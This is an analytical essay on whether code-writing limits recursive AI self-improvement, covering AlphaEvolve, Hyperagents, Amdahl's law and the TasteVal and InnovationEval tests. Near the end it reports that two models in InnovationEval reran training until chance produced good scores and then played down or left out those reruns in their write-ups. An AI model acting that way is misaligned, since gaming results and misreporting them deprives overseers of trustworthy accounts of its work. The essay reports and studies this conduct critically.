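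One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a kernel (a low-level routine) that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. Large matrices have to be split into tiles, and the best split depends on the chip. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve received no description of the hardware and learned only from how long each version took to run. Google Cloud reports that the kernel became 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. A separate scheduling rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

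The first two figures imply that the kernel accounted for roughly 5% of training time, because a kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, and the total fell by 1%. Even a kernel that took no time at all would save only that 5%, so to go further AlphaEvolve has to find savings in many other parts of the process. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) says that its algorithms now run across critical parts of Google's infrastructure.

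The loop is slow because a faster kernel helps AlphaEvolve only when Google trains another Gemini model and uses it in the search. It is also weak, because a 1% saving produces the same model slightly sooner or allows slightly more training. Neither makes Gemini much better at writing kernels. People also choose the targets and write the evaluators. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* reports that when AlphaEvolve proposed a change to a chip design, Google's chip designers checked that it was correct before adopting it.

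### Testing a later improver against an earlier one

A system can keep producing better agents without getting better at improving them, as Liu and colleagues warn, so direct evidence of recursion has to come from a swap test. The test compares the gain of each improver, I, from the same starting agent, A, and budget, B:

gain(I) = score of the best agent that I produces from A within B − score of A

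In a recursive process, the later improver produces the larger gain. Neither improver may edit itself during the test, because the result would then also depend on the new edits. The final scores should come from tasks that were not used to choose the agents.

In a test of this kind, *Hyperagents* froze meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards, then gave each 50 iterations to produce an agent that grades Olympiad mathematics. All the starting agents scored zero. The gains are medians of five runs.

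| Meta agent | Starting task agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.0 |
| Original | Evolved | 0.100 |
| Evolved | Original | 0.620 |
| Evolved | Evolved | 0.630 |

Comparing the first and third rows isolates the effect of the improver, which is large. Agents from the customised Darwin Gödel Machine had a gain of 0.0 in a similar test, so their earlier progress had not made them better improvers in this new field.

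The 0.620 may overstate the advantage of the evolved meta agents, however. The original task agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so fixing the format alone would have raised the score a good deal. An evolved meta agent may also use more computing per iteration, for example to consult its memory. In a longer test, where the meta agents could keep editing themselves, the evolved ones led to a score of 0.640 after 200 iterations and the original one to 0.610, not a significant difference. The evolved meta agents clearly produced improvements faster, but they may not lead to higher scores in the long run.

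The next table sets this evidence beside what each system left unchanged.

| System | What it can rewrite | What stays frozen | Evidence that later improvers are better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | All its software | Hardware | A proof takes the place of a test |
| STOP | The improver program | Weights, scoring, outer loop | Larger gains on five new tasks |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Weights, instruction procedure, parent selection, tests | Indirect in coding; no gain in maths grading |
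| Hyperagents | The agent's code and the editing procedure | Weights, parent selection, tests | Larger gain in maths grading |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Weights, search policy, kinds of edit | Indirect: higher scores over whole runs |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Agents, editing procedure and evaluators | Weights, orchestration, trusted answers | Indirect: higher scores over whole runs |
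| AlphaEvolve | Algorithms, including some that train Gemini | Weights during a run, outer loop, evaluator | Indirect: 1% less training time |

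## Why the deeper levels were thought to depend on writing code

Most of what self-rewriting systems change is program text, so it is natural to conclude that skill at programming determines how deep a system's self-improvement can go. As a chain of premises, the argument is:

1. Optimisers, loss functions and improvers are programs.
2. A search over a fixed menu can return only combinations of parts that the menu's author foresaw.
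3. To reach other designs, a system has to search the space of programs.
4. Blind search in that space is hopeless.
5. Therefore the ability to write good programs is what limits change at the deeper levels.

### The size of program space

If the heater's outer loop can choose among three architectures, three optimisers and three loss functions, there are 27 combinations, and a laptop could train them all in moments. If the loop can write a 20-line program, with 100 options for each line, there are 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰, possible programs. A hundred options is a modest figure, since each line in AutoML-Zero, which built learning algorithms from basic mathematics, combined one of 65 operations with a choice of memory addresses.

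AutoML-Zero tested up to 10,000 programs a second on each processor core. At that speed, a million cores would need about 3 × 10²² years to try 10⁴⁰ programs, roughly two trillion times the age of the universe.

That figure overstates the problem, because a search can stop at the first good program. The search time depends on how rare good programs are and how long each test takes. Real and colleagues estimate that good algorithms for even a trivial task can be as rare as one in 10¹². A thousand cores, each testing 10,000 programs a second, would find one in about a day. But testing an optimiser takes longer, because it requires training a model with it. At 20 minutes per test, roughly the limit in the search that found Lion, 10¹² tests would take 38 million years on one chip.

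Choosing from a menu avoids this difficulty. Real and colleagues point out that earlier search spaces were so dense with good solutions that advanced search methods often did only slightly better than random choice.

Evolution can improve programs through random edits, so it is not hopeless in the way random sampling is. When Real and colleagues started AutoML-Zero from an existing algorithm, evolution adapted it to the task. If data were scarce, it added something like dropout, which reduces overfitting by randomly switching off parts of a network. If training had to be fast, it added a falling learning rate. But random edits do much worse when several lines have to change at once before anything improves.

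### Edits that have to go together

In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) tested this case. They put up to five bugs in a short function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two. Four bugs were misnamed variables, and the fifth changed the two to a three. A single edit had to fix all the bugs.

The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and none of 100,000 attempts fixed all five. A 300-million-parameter language model trained on code changes from GitHub could fix all five. Its success rate hardly depended on how many variables were misnamed, and dropped only with the fifth bug, which was of a different kind. A model that recognises the pattern can correct all the names at once instead of having to find each fix separately by chance, as random mutation does.

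The researchers then used the model inside an evolutionary search. Starting from one mediocre handwritten program, the search produced hundreds of thousands of Python programs that described working simulated robots, a domain the model had not been trained on. They also trained the model on its own successful edits so that it would suggest better ones. This was good evidence for premise 5 in 2022, because the bug test compared two ways of editing the same code and the skilled one did far better.

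However, skilled edits can also narrow a search. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models mutate a small program in chains of 300 successive mutations, keeping every valid result whether or not it was better. They compared the programs' structures, ignoring substitutions such as "left" for "right". In 87% of the chains, over 93% of the mutations returned to a structure the chain had already visited. Classical random mutation did not converge like this.

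The models saw only the current program, with no record of earlier ones, and practical systems use archives and novelty rules to counter the tendency. Still, a model that can write any program in a language may explore little of what the language can express. The result is consistent with the behavior of agents that design architectures, which keep returning to familiar parts.

### A coding tool that helps build its successor

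*Why Copilot Accelerates Timelines* (Trazzi, 2022) makes the most direct case that coding is the scarce input. Copilot is GitHub's tool for suggesting code as a programmer types. Trazzi treated the current version of Copilot and the people building the next one as a single system that improves itself.

Suppose Copilot-N completes 1% of lines perfectly and programmers accept those lines at once. The programmers become about 1% more productive, so they develop Copilot-(N+1) about 1% faster, and that version completes more lines. Later versions might answer questions about research problems, such as which trick from the literature would fix a faulty transformer. Trazzi thought that a version able to plan might eventually take off on its own by "modifying its own code to generate code better". Until then, people would be involved at every stage.

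One commenter objected that development speeds up only if Copilot-(N+1) takes less than 1.01 times as much work to develop as Copilot-N. If each version took 5% more work than the last, then even with a 1% gain in productivity, it would take about 4% longer to develop. Trazzi replied that wider use would supply more data, and that most development time would go on infrastructure, data collection and training. If so, faster coding would speed up only part of the work. Trazzi had also acknowledged that much machine-learning work is not coding.

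Trazzi gave two reasons why code generation might stall, both from a talk by the researcher Jared Kaplan. The first was a shortage of data. GitHub held about 50 billion tokens (word fragments) of Python, excluding duplicates, while GPT-3 had trained on about 300 billion tokens of text. The second was that errors accumulate. If every line has a 1% chance of containing a mistake, the share of programs that are correct falls from 82% at 20 lines to 13% at 200 lines and about 0.004% at 1,000 lines.

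Kaplan suggested getting around the second problem the way people do, by writing bad code and fixing it until it runs. Coding agents now do this, so program length is a much weaker reason to think code is scarce than it was in 2022.

### Zenil's argument for explicit models

*On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (Zenil, 2026) argues more broadly that open-ended self-improvement requires "symbolic model synthesis". This means building an explanation that a system can run, modify and test, such as a program, an equation, a causal model or a formal proof.

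The argument starts with a model that trains only on its own output. If Q is the current model's distribution over outputs and R is its successor's, the successor's expected loss is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) is the entropy of the current model, which the successor can't change. D(Q‖R) measures how far the successor is from the current model, and is zero when the two are identical. The best possible successor under this objective is therefore an exact copy, which is no better than the current model.

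Training on a finite sample makes things worse by reducing diversity. Zenil measures diversity as one minus the sum of the squared probabilities, so two equally likely answers have a diversity of 0.5. If each generation's probabilities are the frequencies in a sample of *N* outputs from the previous one, expected diversity is multiplied by 1 − 1/*N* each generation. With ten outputs per sample, it falls from 0.5 to 0.45 after one generation and to 0.17 after ten.

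An earlier version of the paper presented collapse as inevitable once the share of outside data approaches zero. The later version corrects this. For example, suppose real data make up half of the training mix in the first round, a third in the second, a quarter in the third and so on. In an idealised model without sampling error, only 1% of the original error remains after 99 rounds, even though real data then make up only 1% of the mix. Outside correction can also come from a proof checker, a game's rules or an experiment, none of which counts towards the share of outside data. Zenil objects to loops in which the system generates the candidates, the training targets and the evaluation, with no independent check.

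Zenil tested the two requirements, explicit models and independent checks, separately. The first experiment used 48 environments generated by short programs. From the same 16 observations, a transformer predicted what came next with 54.4% accuracy, while averaging the predictions of all candidate programs that fit them gave 74.8%. The transformer never recovered the exact program, while the best program-based method recovered it 37.5% of the time. Methods that search through short programs had an advantage because short programs had generated the environments.

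In the second experiment, a system that trained on its own conclusions reached 53.8%. It reached 99.0% with independent checks on randomly chosen questions, and 100% with program-guided questions, which also reduced the number of cycles it needed to find the right program. In all three cases the system's conclusions agreed perfectly with the evidence it had accepted, so this agreement didn't show whether the system was improving. Independent evidence accounts for nearly all of the improvement, which supports the need for an evaluator more strongly than the need to write programs.

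Zenil's requirement is functional, so a transformer that builds executable models internally, tests them and keeps those that pass would meet it without a separate symbolic component, while a symbolic module that only reformats the model's own assertions would not. This makes the claim more plausible but harder to refute, because almost any system that made sustained discoveries could be credited with building models in some form. According to Zenil, a counterexample would be a system that keeps improving across changing domains, as confirmed by outside tests, without any equivalent of model-building or independent evaluation.

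### Learning rules that live in weights

One objection to premise 1 is that a learning rule need not be source code. An example is *in-context learning*, which *Context Collapse* (2026) describes as learning from examples in the input without any explicit change to the model's parameters. A language model that reads "notch 1: 3 degrees; notch 2: 6 degrees; notch 4:" can answer 12, even though nobody has trained it on this heater.

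*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) explains how this can work for simple regression problems. Training the transformer is the outer loop, and it produces an inner learning process that runs whenever the transformer reads a prompt.

To see the mechanism in the heater example, suppose the stored weight is 1 and the prompt contains the first two readings. The predictions are 1 and 2 degrees, too low by 2 and 4 degrees. One step of gradient descent on both examples, with a learning rate of 0.1, would raise the weight by 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1. The prediction at notch 4 would then rise from 4 to 8 degrees.

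An attention layer can produce the same 8 without changing the weight. It multiplies each example's error by that example's notch and by the new notch, adds the results and scales the total by 0.1: 0.1 × (2 × 1 × 4 + 4 × 2 × 4) = 4. Adding this to the original prediction of 4 gives 8. *Learning without training* (2025) proves, in a simplified setting, an exact match of this kind with one step of gradient descent. The proof shows that such a model can hold a learning rule in its weights, but not that large language models rely on this one.

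Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, study models that receive earlier outputs with their scores. They prove that attention, with suitable weights, can combine these examples in much the same way as REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes well-rewarded actions more likely. In their experiments, language models shifted towards the high-scoring examples, and attention was strongly correlated with score. DiscoPOP's search similarly prompted GPT-4 with earlier loss functions and their scores, so part of its improver was a skill in GPT-4's weights rather than code in the search program.

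A defender of premise 1 can reply that in-context learning doesn't persist. Once the prompt is gone, the heater's stored weight is still 1, and the next prompt has to supply the examples again. But this reply fails for VeLO and DiscoRL, because their learned rules are stored in weights and carry over to new tasks. Ordinary programs still train and run these rules, but nobody has to write the rules themselves.

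### What an edit to source code can reach

Another objection is that a model's skill at improving AI is in its weights, and editing the training script doesn't change those weights until the next training run.

In their work on introspection, Zhang and colleagues connect this problem with John von Neumann's theory of self-reproducing machines. Von Neumann concluded that such a machine needs a working body and a description of that body. He also thought that machines below a critical size could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build equally or more complex ones. By analogy, a language model that modified itself completely would need a usable description of its own weights and of the machinery that runs them. The description wouldn't have to list every weight, but the researchers find no evidence that current models have such a description.

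The reply is that recursion can run through successive models without any of them editing itself. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2021) compares the code repository to a genome, training to learning over a lifetime, and the trained model to the adult. In this analogy, editing the genome doesn't change the adult but can change its descendants. If a descendant takes over the editing and does it better, the process is recursive.

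This answers the objection in principle, but each generation then requires a training run, and a laboratory can have many well-written edits but not enough computing power to test which ones help.

### People or automated search as the designer

Byrnes mainly argued against premise 3. He expected people, rather than an automated search, to do most of the work of designing the learning algorithm behind human-level general AI, as they had with convolutional networks and PPO. He accepted that automated searches would tune settings and choose between architectures.

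He reasoned that automated design suits algorithms that take little compute to run but are extremely complicated. An image classifier, for example, can run thousands of times a second, and no person could write down everything that distinguishes a truck from a car. By contrast, one run of a learning algorithm can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, but the principles are simple, such as following the gradient or expecting to see again what one has seen before. An automated search can therefore run only a few tests, while a person can understand the whole design.

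The writer Gwern Branwen replied that Byrnes had ignored the research on this kind of search. Gwern's examples included AutoML-Zero, Metz's work on learned optimisers and a 2021 study by Co-Reyes and colleagues. In the 2021 study, an evolutionary search found temporal-difference learning, a standard way to update predictions of future reward. Byrnes answered that this search had found a loss function containing at most 104 bits of information, which ran inside probably thousands of lines of human-written code. The researchers had also chosen a search language that could express known algorithms, so temporal-difference learning was already among the possible results.

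Gwern's examples refute the claim that automated search had never found a learning algorithm, and the later examples of Lion and DiscoRL strengthen the case. Byrnes's point about the division of labour has held up better, since people built the surrounding system in all these cases. Choosing one of the 10⁴⁰ programs in the earlier example takes about 133 bits, so finding even a 20-line program takes more information than Co-Reyes and colleagues' search supplied.

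Language-model agents share features of both sides. They automate design, but they read papers, form hypotheses, and write and test code, much as Byrnes expected human engineers to do. His argument is mainly against slow, uninformed search and gives little reason to doubt an automated engineer.

It does, however, cast doubt on premise 5. If learning algorithms are short and simple, writing them correctly can't be the main difficulty. Lion's update takes three lines, which any competent programmer could have written in 2015, but nobody had a reason to choose those lines over countless others, or test results showing that they worked.

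### Research without self-modifying agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) questioned whether a system needs to rewrite itself for recursive improvement to happen. He argued that if people can automate each task in AI research, the research process can improve recursively. That process could produce self-modifying agents, but they would not be part of it.

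Drexler argued on practical grounds that putting the ability to do AI research inside one autonomous agent makes the engineering harder without a compensating advantage. A central service can collect data from many copies of a system, build an upgraded version, test it and release it to all of them. Whether this counts as "self-modification" depends on where one draws the boundary around the system. Trazzi takes the same view when he considers programmers and Copilot together.

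Someone who thinks that coding is the bottleneck can accept all of this, because Drexler's automated services would still have to write code. But Drexler lists implementation as only one of several separate services, alongside design, optimisation, criticism, adversarial testing and evaluation after release. Even if implementation took no time, the others would be as slow as before.

### Necessary medium and scarce input

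Premise 2 holds, although recombining known parts has produced larger gains than the phrase "fixed menu" suggests. Premise 1 holds only in a weak form, because programs run every learning rule but the rule itself can be a set of trained weights. Premise 3 needs the same qualification, because a search through weights can also find new rules. Premise 4 is correct about random sampling but understates what evolution can achieve.

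Even if all four were true as written, the conclusion wouldn't follow. They support the claim that code is the *necessary medium*, meaning that a system has to express its changes as programs or use programs to train them. Premise 5 claims that code is the *scarce input*, the one whose improvement would speed up the process most. Code can be necessary without being the scarce input, just as debaters need speech but rarely lose because they speak too slowly.

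The gap in the argument is easy to miss because "good programs" can mean two things. If it means programs that contain better ideas, premise 5 is close to a truism, since finding a better optimiser requires coming up with one. If it means programs that run and correctly carry out a given idea, the premise is a substantial claim that experiments can test.

The main constraint on self-improvement can change even if every improvement is still written in code. Suppose a model takes 2 minutes to write a candidate optimiser, and a training run takes 20 minutes to test it. If only one draft in a hundred runs and the others crash at once, each tested candidate takes 200 minutes of writing and 20 of testing. Raising the share that runs to one in ten cuts the writing to 20 minutes and the total from 220 minutes to 40, a 5.5-fold speed-up. Halving the test time instead would save only 10 minutes.

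Once every draft runs, the total is 22 minutes. Writing the code instantly would then make the process only 1.1 times as fast, while halving the test time would make it 1.8 times as fast. Neither change would help much if the model kept proposing optimisers that weren't worth testing.

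## Testing whether code-writing is still the bottleneck

A laboratory could do the same calculation for its research as a whole, but it would need to know how long each part takes and how good AI is at it. Four parts are enough to test the claim about code:

- **Writing code:** turning a description of an experiment into a program that carries it out correctly.
- **Running experiments:** launching jobs, watching them, fixing crashes and waiting for the machines.
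- **Choosing experiments:** deciding what to test next and what to conclude from the result.
- **Having ideas:** coming up with the problem, or with the method that the experiments will test.

OpenAI uses a finer division from the research group Epoch AI. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* lists the six phases as choosing research directions, designing approaches, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating findings. Any such division is rough, because a researcher who spots a bug while reading a result is doing two of these at once.

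### What faster coding does to the whole

Suppose coding takes a fraction *f* of research time and becomes *k* times as fast, while everything else stays the same. The whole process then speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists first used to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. If coding takes half the total time and becomes ten times as fast, the work as a whole speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. If coding becomes infinitely fast, the factor is only 2, because the other half of the work still takes as long as before.

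The table applies this to a project of 100 hours. The hours are invented, but they show how the bottleneck moves.

| Part | Hours at first | Overall speed-up from doing this part twice as fast | Hours once coding is ten times as fast | Overall speed-up from then doing this part twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 50 | 1.33 | 5 | 1.05 |
| Running experiments | 25 | 1.14 | 25 | 1.29 |
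| Choosing experiments | 15 | 1.08 | 15 | 1.16 |
| Having ideas | 10 | 1.05 | 10 | 1.10 |

Coding is the bottleneck at first, and running experiments is the bottleneck afterwards.

The table understates the value of good choices because it treats the parts as independent. A researcher who chooses better needs fewer experiments, which also saves coding and running time. Once coding is ten times as fast, 45 of the remaining 55 hours depend on the number of experiments. Running half as many would cut the total to 32.5 hours, a 1.7-fold speed-up, which is larger than any single-part speed-up in the table.

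The formula also assumes that the amount of work stays fixed, but people write more code when writing it takes less effort. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes more than 800 fixes that its model Claude made in April to reduce one class of errors. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic presents the fixes as work that nobody would otherwise have done, so they don't count as four years saved.

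Amdahl's law is useful for checking claims about productivity. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how their output with its best model compared with what they would produce without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. If coding had been half of their work, faster coding could at most have doubled their output. For faster coding alone to quadruple it, coding would have to have been at least three quarters of their work. If it was less than that, either AI also sped up other parts of their work or the estimates were too high. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and points out that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

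OpenAI asked 101 respondents how much of their team's headcount they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If that trade left output unchanged, each remaining person would produce about 1.7 times as much.

### Writing code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer merged eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

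Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. A long-winded program counts for more than a concise one, and the update rule of the Lion optimiser would count as three lines. The 80% figure is also a poor guide to time saved, because some lines are much harder to write than others. If the 20% that Claude doesn't write had always taken 60% of the coding hours, handing Claude the rest would make coding 1.7 times as fast, not five times.

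Working time would be a better unit than lines of code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces an index of how much research and development AI performs, weighting each task by the time people would need for it. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the work on this index in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The index also has problems, since it relies partly on Claude's own ratings, but 26% of working time is far lower than the 80% figure for lines of code.

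The quality of the code has also improved. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on its most open-ended tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months, although another copy of Claude judged which sessions succeeded. Staff opinions differ, but many think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good.

External benchmarks leave more room for improvement. In October 2026, the coding company Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0, which grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them, a stricter standard than passing tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, the highest score in Anthropic's own comparison.

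The difficulty also depends a lot on the kind of code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate was only 25% for tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. This low rate is compatible with AI writing most of a laboratory's code, because a line counts as Claude's even if an engineer had to correct the approach along the way, while OpenAI counts a task as a success only if nobody stepped in.

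People also have to review the code that agents write, and Anthropic says this has become a new bottleneck. Suppose that 10 of the 50 coding hours in the example go to review and can't be reduced. Writing the code ten times as fast then speeds up the project by a factor of 1.6 instead of 1.8. The speedup could be even smaller, because more code means more to review. Anthropic now also has Claude check every proposed change. In a retrospective test, this automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

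### Running experiments

Agents are much better at looking after experiments than at writing serving code. OpenAI put their success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol also post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from what OpenAI called a fairly underspecified prompt. Post-training shapes a model's behaviour and skills after it has learned to predict text.

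The clearest evidence comes from a study in which AI agents handled the engineering but failed at the research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers by other researchers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and GPU credits. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and checks, and compiled finished papers. They hit frequent technical obstacles and solved all but one, a bug in the software that ran the agent. Before the study, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors.

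Across all kinds of research task, OpenAI's success rates are lower but rising fast.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

A 46% success rate saves less time than it suggests, because someone has to check which attempts failed. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking the agent's work takes half an hour, and a person redoes every failure from scratch. At a 23% success rate, the average human time is 0.5 + 0.77 × 3 = 2.8 hours, only slightly less than without the agent. At 46% it is 2.1 hours, a speed-up of 1.4, and at 79% it would be 1.1 hours, a speed-up of 2.7. Doubling the success rate from 23% to 46% therefore makes delegation clearly worthwhile instead of nearly pointless. The true gain may be larger, since a failed attempt often produces something useful.

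Some of the rise may not come from better models. The mix of tasks changed between March and October, so researchers may have learned what to delegate. OpenAI's September report excluded uncertain outcomes from its success charts, and more than half of its successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human help, as The Rundown AI noted. The report also found that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. But the supply of computing power had grown too, so agents may not have caused the increase.

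An agent that works around the clock shortens the delays between runs, but it can't make a training run finish sooner unless it also makes the training code faster. Anthropic tests this skill in every new model by giving it code that trains a small model and asking it to speed the code up while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. Even so, Mythos Preview's gain is far larger than the skilled person's on the same code, which shows that better code-writing can also shorten the time experiments take to run.

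### Choosing experiments

Most measures of AI research don't separate choosing an experiment from coding it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates them by dividing the work between two agents. The Researcher, the model under test, describes an experiment in words but can't write or run experiment code. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, implements the experiment, runs it and reports the result. The Researcher then decides what to try next.

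The eight tasks include selecting training data, training language models and modelling human preferences. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on a single H100, an Nvidia AI chip, or after 120 hours in total. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, to take the Researcher's role with the same Coder and budgets. The experts first spent 4 to 16 hours on the relevant literature. The best expert attempt at each task served as the baseline.

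The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the best expert needs 40 GPU-hours to reach a given score and a model needs 20 to reach the same score, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it chose experiments more efficiently than the best expert. It also cost about $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

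TasteVal bears on the bottleneck claim because it varies the Researcher while keeping the Coder fixed. OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, had a multiplier of 0.07, so replacing it with Opus 5.5 made the same coding ability about 33 times as productive per GPU-hour. The choice of experiments therefore matters a great deal. We can't conclude that coding matters less, because Jaffe and Sherburn didn't also test one Researcher with a series of better Coders.

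The multiplier measures speed, and the quality of the final result has improved more slowly. The leading models' final score relative to the expert's has doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The strongest experts were also better at judging whether a result was meaningful. They measured how much scores varied from run to run and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

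The tasks are also tidier than most research because each has a fast, reliable score. Jaffe and Sherburn made "messy" versions of four tasks, in which the Researcher didn't know how the scoring worked and had to build its own measure of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had the score available, so the lower figures probably understate how the models would compare with people who also worked without it.

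Anthropic's evidence from real work is more mixed. Its researchers found 129 moments when a colleague working with Claude had made a bad choice that led to a detour, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, judged the suggestions against the colleagues' choices. It preferred the suggestions of the best November 2025 model 51% of the time and those of Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the colleague had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Taking 64% and 20% at face value, a model would make the better choice more than half the time only if over two thirds of the colleagues' decisions were detours.

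Agents have also designed whole series of experiments. Anthropic had its agents work on using a weak model to supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

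The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study made poor choices when they had no score to improve. One had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but after five hours it had some positive results from the first and dropped the other two. Both agents rejected their most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours, based on small or artificial datasets, and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

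The original researchers then reviewed the agents' two papers and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They knew an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions, so they may have been harsh. But AI reviewers had already raised many of the same objections during the work, and the agents had responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing better experiments. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, and nearly all the failures recurred.

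### Having ideas

The original researchers thought the agents' first hypotheses were similar to their own, so those rejections don't seem to be due to a lack of ideas. The agents had reasonable starting points but gave up on them too soon.

However, Jaffe and Sherburn found no invented methods when they sorted 540 of the models' official submissions by originality. They called a submission "tuned" if it followed an existing recipe, "composed" if it combined published parts, "modified" if it changed the structure of at least one part, and "invented" if at least one part was absent from the literature. They also found no invented methods in about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs.

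This result doesn't clearly show a limit specific to AI, because none of the experts' submissions reached the top category. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. An assigned problem and forty GPU-hours probably leave little room for invention. Better runs did contain more composed and modified work, so modest originality was associated with success.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test in which a model must invent a post-training method, which is then compared with one that people recently published. The first comparison is with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the SDPO paper, each had 3,000 GPU-hours, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat.

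Neither model came close to matching SDPO's gain over the existing method. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of that gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Its method also slowed training, and correcting for this reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its own. A laboratory that used such agents would have to check every claimed discovery, which adds to the work that remains when coding gets faster.

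Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training did better, but still fell short of the paper's score. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly reimplementing SDPO. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to implement it, but gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 didn't reach the original score even when given the paper's text. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas, not just having them, remains a bottleneck. This is the best recent evidence that code still matters, although giving up on a method known to work is at least partly a failure of judgement.

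People still supply most of the direction inside the laboratories. In OpenAI's September data, researchers rarely used agents for high-level planning, possibly because agents plan badly or because researchers prefer to do it themselves. When interviewers asked about some of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's staff credited them to people. For the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining. They also complained about the agents' research judgement, but one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

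### Why TasteVal and InnovationEval seem to disagree

Two tests reported in the same month differ in almost everything that could affect the result. The headline finding of one was that AI chose experiments better than experts, and that of the other was that AI failed to match a single human paper.

| | TasteVal | InnovationEval |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Raise the score on a given problem | Invent a training method |
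| Computing budget | 40 GPU-hours | 3,000 GPU-hours |
| Who writes the code | Always Claude Opus 4.8 | The model under test |
| Human baseline | Best expert attempt under the same budgets | A published method |
| Measure | Computing needed to match the baseline | Share of the published gain |
| Main result | Opus 5.5: 2.3 times as efficient | GPT-5.6 Sol: 15% of the gain |

The baselines account for part of the difference. TasteVal's experts had a few days and one chip, while SDPO is a published success that Epoch AI picked after the fact. Many human projects with the same aim presumably produced nothing worth a paper, so a model that fails to match SDPO could still be as good as a typical researcher. Nobody tested this by giving a group of people 3,000 GPU-hours and the same instructions.

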